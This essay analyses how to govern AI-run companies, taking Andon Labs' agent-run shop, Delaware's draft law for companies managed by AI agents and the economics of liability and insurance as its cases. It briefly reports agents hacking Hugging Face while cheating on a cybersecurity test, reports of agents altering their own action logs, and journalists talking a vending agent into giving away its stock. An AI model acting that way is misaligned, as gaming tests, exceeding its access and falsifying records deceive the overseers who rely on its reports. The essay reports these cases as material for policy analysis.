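# Governing AI-run companies with combined layers of regulation, licensing, bonds, insurance, ratings and purpose limits

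## What an AI-run company is and what each instrument does

An AI-run company is one in which AI agents make the daily business decisions and few or no people work in management. An AI agent is a system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. The agents pick suppliers, set prices and spend money, and they may also hire people. Somebody still owns the company and, for now, somebody also signs its contracts.

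Company law and licensing developed for managers whom a court can question, fine or bar from business. For AI-run companies, lawmakers and researchers have proposed applying several instruments, or layers, to the same company so that one makes up for what another lacks. Delaware has a draft law for companies managed by AI agents. Nuclear power and merchant shipping have operated under layered systems for decades.

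### Using AI and being run by it

Many companies use AI heavily without being AI-run. In 2025 the consultancy BCG distinguished "AI-first" firms, where agents do much of the work and people oversee them, from "AI-only" firms, where a central agent directs a network of specialised agents and there are no human employees. BCG wrote that no true AI-only firm existed. It expected human founders to keep setting the mission and signing the documents, because no jurisdiction recognised an AI system as a legal person.

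The AI-run company sits between these two. Whether a company is AI-run depends on who makes the decisions, and headcount is a poor guide to that. A shop with ten clerks is AI-run if an agent chooses the stock and writes the rota. A bank that scores loans with a model is not AI-run as long as a credit committee sets the limits and can stop the lending. In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025) names algorithmic trading firms and Amazon's supply-chain systems as early versions of autonomous organisations, but these operate inside companies with ordinary management, so they fall on the "uses AI" side.

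Benedict also explains that the difference matters to a regulator because most regulation assumes that an authority can identify who made a decision, hold that person to account, and do so within its own territory. All three assumptions hold for the bank, but they are less reliable for a company whose decisions come from agents on rented servers and whose owners may be anonymous.

### What exists in late 2026

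The best documented case of an AI-run company is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs opened on 1 April 2026 and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of. Andon Labs is a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a budget of $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, had instructions to make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, interviewed applicants by phone and picked the staff. It works through security cameras, email, a phone line and the credit card.

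People do more of the work at Luna's store than the co-founder Lukas Petersson suggested when he claimed "full autonomy" for Luna apart from the signing of the lease, a claim repeated in NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Andon Labs also obtained the permits, legally employs every worker and handles personnel matters. When Luna cancels a shift, people sort out the pay. Clerks do all the physical work. One of them told *IEEE Spectrum* it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor, though he also called it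 a "decent manager". An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires for *The First Human Fired by AI* described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity".

The shop's first dismissal, in August 2026, shows the division of labour. The press reported that an AI had fired a human. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the sequence of events. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. When one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna gave warnings and extra training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs stepped in, told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

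So Luna makes most of the routine decisions, while people prompt, check or execute at least some of the legally significant ones. Andon Market fits the definition of an AI-run company in its daily trade, but the company behind it has human managers and is the tenant and the employer.

The shop has done badly. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also failed to schedule anyone to work, which closed the shop for three days. NDTV reported a loss of $13,000 in the first weeks. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice thirteen days after the opening, reported that revenue was growing. Both statements may well be true, which shows the risk of relying on a company's account of itself. By mid-September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000.

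Other experiments are similar. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona, with human baristas. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The San Francisco startup Skyfall AI has bought three small digital businesses and runs them with a network of agents called Steve-001, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, cites Skyfall's own figures, which show that one business has more than doubled its monthly revenue and another's is 3% below its level at purchase. The third is too new to judge.

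Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up web businesses and try to make money from them, produced less flattering and probably more informative results. Fifteen businesses made twelve sales in total, and each lost between $18 and $503. These were tiny ventures, and the losses are not necessarily permanent. The vending machines Andon Labs started with also lost money at first, but leading models ran them profitably by the end of 2025, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French account of the lab's history.

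The same account describes Pion, a platform that Andon Labs announced in September 2026. Pion lets outsiders hand a business over to agents with access to email, banking and a phone. It is a research preview with a waiting list. Andon Labs provides the guaranteed wages and the human review at Andon Market, but someone else who hands a company to agents may provide neither.

### The six instruments

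Rules, the most familiar instrument, state what a company must or must not do, and a regulator punishes breaches. For example, Luna did not always tell job applicants that they were speaking to an AI, according to bzh.life. A legislature could require that disclosure in one sentence, but checking whether the company complies takes much more work.

A licence is official permission to operate, which an authority can refuse, limit or withdraw. Licensing is useful for AI-run companies partly because the authority can require an applicant to name who is legally responsible before the company trades. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that today's technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and was authorised to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it.

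A bond here is not the kind investors buy, but money or a third party's guarantee that the company puts up in advance and forfeits if it breaks its obligations. A capital floor requires the company to hold a minimum amount of its own assets, which remain under its control. An AI agent running the company can therefore lose that capital quickly, but it can't give away a bond in someone else's custody. *Wall Street Journal* reporters, for example, once talked the agent behind an Andon Labs vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

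An insurer charges the company a premium and, in return, promises to pay for certain harms. The premium puts a price on the company's risk and can fall when the company becomes safer.

A rating is an outsider's published judgement of a company's safety or soundness, and certificates and audit results count as ratings. The organisation that does the testing is called a verifier. A rating changes a company's behaviour only if an insurer, a licensing office or a customer acts on it.

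The last instrument is the purpose limit, a binding restriction on what the company may pursue. For example, a charter might allow a company to run bookshops but forbid it to lend money. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that even where AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising, because training leaves their goals opaque. An agent's actual goal may therefore differ from the purpose in the charter, so somebody has to check what the agent is pursuing.

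| Instrument | What it produces | What information it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A minimum standard of conduct, with a penalty | Which precautions are worth requiring; whether this company takes them |
| Licence | Permission | Who answers for the company; whether it meets the conditions, at the start and later |
| Bond (or capital floor) | Money set aside before any harm | How large the harm could be; proof that the company broke an obligation |
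| Insurance | A price for risk, and money after harm | How often harm occurs and what it costs; how much care this company takes |
| Rating | A judgement | Access to the company's systems and records; a standard to judge them against |
| Purpose limit | A boundary | What the agents in fact pursue; who has the right to object |

The right-hand column is the hardest to satisfy because in most rows somebody has to know how the company really behaves, and the company knows this best. The people running a layer can take the company's word, use another layer's finding, or gather outside evidence, which is information they collect themselves.

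### The judgment-proof problem

The threat of being sued gives a company a reason to avoid harm, because it would have to pay for the harm it does. The main weakness of relying on lawsuits in place of most of these instruments is that a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. A court can order such a company to pay any sum, but the company can lose only what it has, so it has less reason to avoid harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

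Suppose a company with $1 million in assets could cause an accident that costs other people $10 million. The yearly chance of the accident is 2% without special care, and 1% with care that costs $50,000 a year. Care reduces society's expected loss from $200,000 a year to $100,000. Because that saving is more than the $50,000 cost, the company ought to take care.

The company, however, loses only its $1 million if the accident happens, and then it closes. Its expected loss is $20,000 a year without care and $10,000 with it. Care saves the company $10,000 and costs $50,000, so even a well-meaning company that calculates correctly takes none.

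Care lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so on average it saves the company 1% of what it has at stake. That saving exceeds the $50,000 cost of care only when the stake is above $5 million. (If courts made the company pay only when it had been careless, care would remove the whole 2% risk of paying, and a stake above $2.5 million would be enough, though a company with $1 million would still fall short.) A capital floor or a bond above $5 million would therefore make care worthwhile. But a company worth $1 million cannot raise that sum alone, and a guarantor who provides it will want to know how careful the company is.

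Shavell also showed that judgment-proof companies do too much of the risky activity. The company in the example imposes an expected cost of $200,000 a year on others but would pay only $20,000 of it on average. If the business earns $60,000 a year before accident costs, its owner can expect to gain $40,000 a year from running it, even though everybody taken together, including the owner, can expect to lose $140,000.

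Compulsory full insurance can correct both faults. It has to be compulsory because no company would willingly pay around $200,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. Suppose the insurer charges exactly the expected harm and can see whether the company takes care. The premium is then $200,000 without care and $100,000 with it, so the company spends $50,000 on care to save $100,000. A business that cannot earn the combined $150,000 for care and the premium rightly shuts down.

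Now suppose the insurer cannot tell whether the company is careful. It charges the same premium either way, so the company gains nothing from being careful, whereas without insurance it would gain at least $10,000 a year. Victims benefit because they get paid, but accidents are no rarer.

Andon Market's three-year lease comes to $270,000 in rent, and by September Luna had $60,000 left. The landlord can rely on Andon Labs for the rent because it signed the lease. If the shop had been a separate company with no backer, a court could have awarded the landlord the full rent, but he would have collected only a fraction of it. Anyone who set up many AI-run companies, each with a small budget, would create a large number of judgment-proof ones.

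Shavell's argument also assumes that whoever runs the company weighs costs and responds to them, which an AI may not do reliably. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which most language models did barely better than guessing at profit-maximisation problems. Those models are old by now, but an agent that loses track of its own attendance policy may also overlook a discount on its premium. An attentive human owner who reads the insurer's bill can respond in its place. Without such an owner, instruments that work through money are less effective, and the case for a direct rule or for a licence that an authority can withdraw is stronger.

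### Why combine rules with liability

A rule requires a company to take care, whether or not the company calculates that care is worth the cost. Its weakness, which Shavell set out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), is that regulators usually know less than companies do about the companies' risks and what it costs to reduce them. This favours liability, the duty to pay for harm after it occurs. Liability also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts act only when harm has happened. Rules are favoured because companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or may escape suit because the harm is spread thinly across many people or is hard to trace.

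Suppose a second company also has $1 million in assets, but its worst accident would cost only $1 million. For this company, the $50,000 of care would prevent only $10,000 of expected harm a year, so it would be a waste. Liability leads the company to the right decision, because it would have to pay for the accident in full and still chooses not to buy the extra care. A regulator who cannot tell the two companies apart must either impose a rule that burdens the safer one or impose no rule and leave the more dangerous one careless. If regulation and liability are used together, the rule can require a modest minimum of care from every company, and liability can push companies with both large risks and large assets to do more. Shavell concluded that using both is often best, and in a formal model published the same year he found that the required standard should then be lower than if the rule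 were used alone.

Regulation and liability also add up in a simpler way. For the dangerous company with $1 million, taking care costs $50,000, and the threat of a lawsuit already gives it a $10,000 incentive to do so. A penalty for breaking the rule has to supply only the remaining $40,000. If the penalty takes everything the company has, inspectors need about a 4% chance each year of catching a careless company, compared with 5% without liability. The saving is small because the company has so little to lose, and it grows with the company's assets.

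Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar result with a different argument in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). They looked at negligence, where a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. Companies often don't know in advance how much care a court will require, so they may take too little or too much. A safety rule can correct the shortfall, and it can be less strict than it would need to be without liability. The argument fits AI-run companies well, because courts have rarely had to decide what reasonable care means for a shop that an agent manages. Blycha and colleagues describe an even more basic legal question as open, which is whether whoever deploys an agent should pay for the harm it causes regardless of fault.

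Both analyses depend on the second instrument adding something the first lacks. In Shavell's case, liability draws on what the company knows and on harm that has occurred, while the rule draws on what the regulator can find out beforehand. An insurer who inspects the company adds a third source of information, but one who only reads the regulator's file adds money and very little knowledge. Because inspecting a company costs more than reading a file, the layers tend to be based on the same information.

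A shared input is a source of information that two or more layers rely on, so an error in it affects all of them. If an insurer sets a company's premium and a licensing office renews its licence based on the same audit, a mistaken audit can give a dangerous company both a low premium and a renewed licence.

Circular reliance occurs when two layers accept each other's output as evidence, directly or through other layers. For example, an insurer may cover a company because it holds a licence, while the licensing office grants the licence because the company has insurance, so neither has examined the company itself.

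## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI agents

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would apply several of these layers to a new kind of company, the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which an AI agent manages and a single owner funds. AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials lift some rules for the companies they admit. Delaware's decisions matter elsewhere because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

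No legislator had introduced the bill by the end of November 2026. Quinn's explainer of 19 November still linked to the June text. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary from 30 November, describes the bill as waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee responsible for the draft, said in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* that the state's wider AI Commission still had questions about it. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house to pass because it imposes a tax.

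The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment. The final report is due within six months of the last test. If officials take the full six months allowed to open the sandbox, that report could arrive after the law has expired, and legislators would have only interim reports, which are optional, when deciding whether to extend the law.

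### Admission and exemptions

Admission to the sandbox is effectively a licence, which a Sandbox Committee would grant (§§ 8002 to 8006). Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, would chair it. The other nine voting members would be the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, two lawyers and two AI specialists appointed by the Governor, and two people appointed by the Secretary of State. Approval would take six votes.

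An applicant must be a company or other entity organised in Delaware. It describes what it wants to test and the risks to others, explains how it would wind the test down, discloses past convictions and regulatory trouble, and provides proof of its capital. It also swears that it can switch its AI agent off. The Secretary of State has ten business days to review the application, consult other agencies and make a recommendation. The Committee must decide within 30 days of the filing. It can extend the deadline to 60 days, and beyond that only if the applicant agrees.

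The Committee judges from the application whether the applicant understands its innovation and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor and end it while protecting the businesses it deals with. The Committee may ask for more information, but nobody has to test the agent, and 30 days leaves little time to arrange a test.

An applicant can also list other Delaware laws and licensing requirements from which it wants to be exempt. The agency in charge of each can refuse, and its refusal binds the Committee. Criminal law and consumer-protection law always apply. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, and his fellow member Allan Kyle told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that they couldn't foresee which exemptions companies would request.

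One layer can therefore remove others, because a business that would normally need a specialist licence could operate with the Committee's approval alone. The agency's veto is a safeguard, but the agency has to answer within the same ten business days. It has little information beyond the application and its own past dealings with the applicant, so a misleading application could deceive both the agency and the Committee.

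### What an AIC must tell the businesses it deals with

An AIC may test its innovation only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, so individuals are excluded. Griffith cites this as a protection for the general public. Because Andon Market sells to individual shoppers, it could not run as an AIC during the trial.

Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose its owner's name and registration number, the liability shield, the date the test ends and where to complain, and must state that the state does not endorse the test (§ 8008). A counterparty that goes ahead accepts that only Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, can hear a dispute over the transaction.

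The list leaves out how much money the AIC has, so a supplier would learn that it normally can't collect from the owner, but not how much it could collect from the AIC. The Committee could easily fix this, since it is allowed to add to the list. Bystanders are harder to help, because someone whose personal data the agent leaks may never have dealt with the AIC and so would have received no warning.

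### Capital, purpose and the log

The draft includes a capital floor. An AIC is "adequately capitalized" under § 81-102 if it meets five conditions on the day in question:

- it can continue as a going concern;
- it has sufficient capital for its line of business;
- it can pay its debts as they fall due;
- its total assets exceed its total liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum capital amount;
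- its cash and near-cash at least equal that minimum.

A contingent liability is a sum the company will owe only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure or formula for it.

Cash in a pledged or restricted account doesn't count towards the fifth condition, so the company must be free to spend the money, unlike money posted as a bond.

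The purpose limit is the AIC's statement of purpose, a "reasonably detailed" description of its business that the owner files with the state. Any lawful purpose except banking is allowed. Spotlight Delaware asked John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's principal author, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled and said "fair enough", but he did not believe a company would do it.

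The owner may amend the statement of purpose at any time (§ 81-202), which makes it a weak limit. The sandbox rules partly make up for this, because the Secretary of State can suspend an AIC for going beyond its approved application, even if its amended statement allows the activity (§ 8009(e)). But the owner's personal liability for exceeding the AIC's purpose depends on the statement, so an owner who widens it first could lose the licence and still keep the liability shield. A court might decide otherwise, because the required disclosure describes the shield as covering only transactions that involve the approved innovation.

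The AI agent must document every action it takes in a signed record (§ 81-301), and an electronic signature is enough. The owner can read the log, and the Secretary of State can ask for it. The June text doesn't require anyone to review the log routinely or to store a copy where the agent can't alter it. Griffith has described logs that an attorney reviews, and Fasken describes limits encoded in the agent, which it must check before acting. Neither is in the June text, though the Committee could add such safeguards by rule.

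### Suspension and dissolution

The Secretary of State may suspend an AIC or order its dissolution immediately if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the owner has broken the sandbox rules, committed a crime, engaged in a deceptive practice, gone beyond the approved activity, or harmed the state's interests. The owner can appeal to the Committee, which the Secretary of State chairs.

A creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary of State can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for cause (§ 81-601). Causes include having too little capital, engaging in unlawful activity, acting outside the statement of purpose and going 30 days without an AI agent.

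Critics cited in Fasken's commentary ask what happens to an AIC's contracts when it shuts down. The draft partly addresses this by requiring each applicant to submit a wind-down plan and the owner to continue any ongoing duties or find somebody else to perform them. Creditors the AIC knows about have at least 120 days after receiving notice to make a claim. But these procedures only distribute whatever money is left.

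The courts have very little power over the officials. Section 8004 exempts the Committee's rules and decisions from judicial review under Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, and § 8006 rules out any other appeal against a decision on admission. A rejected applicant cannot appeal, and neither can a competitor or neighbour who thinks the Committee has admitted a dangerous company. Outsiders would also struggle to judge whether a company is dangerous, because the records that companies submit are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

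### What protection the owner gets

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to enter the sandbox is the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. The basic shield in § 81-303(a) is the same as that of any limited liability company (LLC). The AIC's debts are its own, and ownership alone does not make the owner liable for them.

When a company can't pay a claim, the claimant sometimes argues that the owner should pay because the company was only the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. Section 81-303(c) of the draft blocks both arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act that caused the harm. If it was not, the claimant may make either argument but still has to win under ordinary law, which is hard.

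Under the June text, an owner who undercapitalises an AIC loses only the extra protection in § 81-303(c) and keeps the basic shield. Press accounts usually report that the owner loses the shield, and Patibanda-Sanchez herself said the same in an article with John Nay, the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai. Their article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), lists failure to capitalise the company as an exception to the owner's protection.

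Even if the AIC has enough capital, its owner is liable if the owner used it for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its statement of purpose. "Willful" here includes cases where someone should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. Owners also remain liable for their own conduct under other law (§ 81-302), so a victim could still sue an owner for carelessly choosing or configuring the agent.

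The owner's duty to provide capital is harder to interpret. The owner must put in enough cash at the start and add whatever is "necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" (§ 81-402). If it doesn't, a creditor can enforce the duty on the AIC's behalf (§ 81-403). Suppose an AIC with $400,000 and no debts loses a lawsuit for $2 million, and the minimum capital is $250,000. It then needs assets of more than $2.25 million. Read literally, the draft obliges the owner to add over $1.85 million, which would let the AIC pay the whole judgment but leave the owner very little protection from liability. But § 81-303(a) rules out making an owner pay the AIC's debts "by way of contribution" merely because it is the owner. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. Zeberkiewicz's comparison with an ordinary LLC suggests that he did not intend unlimited top-ups, and the legislature could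 settle this by stating where the duty ends.

Even if the owner's duty is unlimited, it is worth no more than the owner's assets. In the sandbox, the owner is itself a company or similar entity, usually with limited liability of its own. It must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but no provision requires it to remain so.

### Who would notice a missing liability

Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum at $250,000. An AIC has $400,000 in cash, no other assets, and $100,000 of liabilities on its books. An outsider then discovers that the agent promised to compensate a customer if a product fails, which could cost another $200,000.

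| | According to the books | With the promise included |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and total assets | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Liabilities | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Minimum capital | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Assets must exceed | $350,000 | $550,000 |
| Result | Passes by $50,000 | Fails by $150,000 |

The cash condition doesn't reveal the problem, because $400,000 is above $250,000 either way.

The result also depends on how one values the promise, and the draft has no rule for that. In the insolvency case *Xonics Photochemical* (1988), Judge Richard Posner reasoned that a contingent liability should be discounted by the chance that it falls due. If the product has a 20% chance of failing, the promise counts as $40,000, and the AIC passes with $10,000 to spare. An AIC can therefore pass the test by using an optimistic estimate of that chance.

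The agent keeps the books but may have overlooked the promise, much as Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. The owner can see every record and has some reason to look, because the protection in § 81-303(c) depends on the AIC's true finances on the day of the harm, whatever the owner believed. But an owner who finds the promise has to pay in more than $150,000, and an owner with few assets has little to lose by not looking. The Secretary of State can inspect records but has to know what to ask for, and the records come from the company. A creditor can go to court over missing capital but has no right under the draft to see the books. The customer knows about the promise but not the AIC's finances.

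An error in this figure would affect four decisions, because the figure is used to help decide whether the AIC enters the sandbox, whether the owner has the extra protection, whether the AIC may pay money out to the owner and whether a court has grounds to dissolve it.

The draft doesn't require an insurer or an auditor, either of which might have found the promise. No verifier has to rate the company or its agent. An AIC "may" buy insurance, and § 81-704 mentions only cover for liability connected with being the owner. The same section requires the AIC to reimburse its owner for most losses from lawsuits over the owner's role as owner, which leaves less for other claimants. If the AIC becomes insolvent, its $1,000 annual tax has first priority.

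A floor of $250,000 would also do little about the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example of a $10 million accident, a company with $250,000 at stake would save only $2,500 a year by spending $50,000 on care. The Secretary of State or a court could, however, interpret the requirement of "sufficient capital" for the line of business as grounds for demanding far more.

### The case for the draft

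Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that the law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without people. They expect agents to do business whether or not legislators approve, and they think a ban would fail. A legal entity gives injured parties an identifiable defendant with capital to pay claims. The sandbox would let officials watch such companies and shut them down before the state decides on permanent rules. They argue that if the United States offers no accountable place for this activity, it will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

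The draft does make an AIC easier to sue in one important respect. Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to prove when software makes the decisions. Under § 81-103, the law would presume that an AIC knows whatever its agent has stored or can derive, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. A claimant wouldn't have to prove what happened inside a model. Fasken cautions that nobody knows how these presumptions would work in practice.

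Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, supports the project for a different reason. He told reporters for WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that Delaware, as the leading place to form companies, "would be irresponsible to ignore this".

An AIC gives victims a visible defendant, which is a clear improvement over anonymous software. But most businesses that use agents today are ordinary companies with an address and human managers, and victims can already sue them. The draft offers the owners of these businesses stronger protection against claims that the company was its owner's instrument or agent, in return for meeting a minimum capital requirement and accepting supervision. Nobody can judge whether this exchange is good for the public until the Secretary of State sets the minimum.

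### The case against

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that the AIC was "a solution in search of a problem" and that he worried about "outsourcing liability", WHYY reports. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thinks the draft law may be an attempt to give companies legal certainty, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. But he expects an "overly generous liability shield" that nobody has justified well.

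Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies could cause. He hopes the officials in charge would keep hazardous businesses out, but he sees no guarantee of this in the proposal. The text supports him, since it excludes only banking and leaves every other business to the Committee's judgement.

State Representative Frank Burns, a Democrat, told Delaware Public Media that the shield would "encourage riskier models to be used". This follows from the judgment-proof problem if the shield lowers what an owner could lose. He also noted that much of the drafting came before the public learned of security breaches by AI agents. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

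In WHYY's report, Callahan replied to such worries by distinguishing a technical sandbox, which is a sealed computing environment, from a regulatory one. He compared the first to a firewall and the second to a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is sound, but a fire code depends on inspectors who enter buildings, and the draft allows officials to inspect an AIC's records without requiring them to. Reading the logs also won't be enough if an agent can alter them, and Fasken's commentary mentions reports of agents that did so.

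The dispute reached Congress in late October 2026. James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he also warned of the risk of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use state rules to lock out competitors. Comer demanded documents by 9 November, including internal AI chat logs. Meyer, a Democrat, questioned the letter's timing, five days before an election, and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

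Democrats then won the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will lose the chair in January. His successor may still pursue the matter, because incoming Democratic chairs have promised considerable oversight of AI companies.

### The Secretary of State's several roles

Much of the system depends on the Secretary of State. She recommends whom to admit, chairs the Committee that decides and appoints two of its members. She also sets the minimum capital, inspects records, issues emergency rules, suspends companies and chairs the body that hears their appeals. The Governor appoints the Secretary of State, so at least seven of the Committee's ten voting members would owe their seats to the Governor or to someone the Governor chose. The Governor's and the Secretary's appointees can be dismissed at will.

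She also promotes Delaware to companies. "If you're building something game-changing, Delaware is where you want to be," she told AI developers in a Delaware News announcement of the sandbox project. Taxes and fees from registered companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and she told the AI Commission in June that a new type of entity would be a "huge benefit" to it. The trial would raise very little, since a thousand AICs at $1,000 each would pay $1 million a year. Delaware would earn substantial revenue only if the trial went well enough for the state to make the AIC permanent, and she would help judge whether it had.

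Norm Ai's role in the project raises a similar concern. The company leads a public-private partnership to develop the framework, and the state paid it $10,000 for consulting in September 2026. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the Fortune article presenting the plan came from the official who would run it and the founder whose firm helped design it. Patibanda-Sanchez told Bloomberg Law that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. She may well mean that, but it would be easier to believe if an independent body set the capital floor or heard the appeals.

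### Companies can choose their jurisdiction

An owner who dislikes Delaware's conditions can register elsewhere, or may not need a new law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that existing company law already lets software control a company. A person forms an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The person then transfers the necessary property to the company and resigns as its only member, which leaves the company with no owner but still bound by the agreement. A model statute that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the agreement can override.

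Other lawyers dispute Bayern's reading, including Matthew Scherer in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Government Technology reported that Patibanda-Sanchez herself once said an AI agent probably could not start a Delaware LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. The draft closes Bayern's route for AICs, because an AIC dissolves when it has no owner and AICs can't own one another directly. It does not change the law for ordinary LLCs.

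Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) built on Bayern's argument. The title is his term for legal entities that have no human controllers. He expected these entities to do best in crime and other antisocial activity, where having nobody to imprison is the greatest advantage. He also thought governments would be almost unable to stop them, because most types of company in most countries allow an algorithm to take control, and governments, especially in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration quickly and cheaply, so a strict jurisdiction mostly loses business, and jurisdictions that earn registration fees have a reason to be lenient.

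The incentive is strong because Delaware can collect fees from companies that cause harm in other states. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered when they decide whether its owner must pay its debts, and § 81-104 of the draft repeats that rule. If Delaware later made the AIC permanent, its liability shield could limit what a victim in Ohio recovers, while Delaware kept the annual tax.

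Signs of such competition appeared in 2026. Fasken's commentary describes Texas and Nevada as direct challengers to Delaware's lead in registrations. In April the billionaire Mark Cuban urged states to let anyone incorporate with an AI agent, predicting that the "first to market makes a killing". Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project.

Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill in May for companies that AI agents could run, with human shareholders optional. Even the most autonomous form needs a human legal representative and a founder with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). After criticism of the bill, the governing party's leader in the Senate announced changes in August that would require responsible humans, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno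 propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. The minister Federico Sturzenegger has said in a speech that humans will supervise the companies and only their operation will be autonomous, La Nación reported in *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026).

Political pressure can push against leniency, which LoPucki tends to underrate. But an owner who wants to avoid supervision needs only one permissive jurisdiction. This also weakens Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's warning about activity moving offshore. An AIC must carry that label in its name, publicly name its owner and use a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware. Companies that want to be accountable will accept these requirements, but an owner who wants anonymity can form an ordinary LLC or go abroad, whether or not the sandbox exists.

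A federal licence would at least stop companies from choosing the most lenient state. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed one for AI companies in general, modelled on the oversight of national banks. The largest companies would need approval from Congress and the rest a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She has not introduced the proposal as a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company". For companies registered abroad, a government would have to set conditions for doing business in its territory, as ports do for ships registered in countries with lenient rules.

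## OpenAI's charitable purpose and the purpose-bound AI company

The owner of a Delaware AIC could rewrite its statement of purpose at any time. Other legal forms make a purpose much harder to change. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and still has a legally binding mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. People manage OpenAI, so it isn't an AI-run company. But it is a useful test case because two attorneys general, a co-founder's lawsuit and a cyberattack by OpenAI's own agents have put pressure on its purpose limit.

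### Who can change a purpose and who can sue over it

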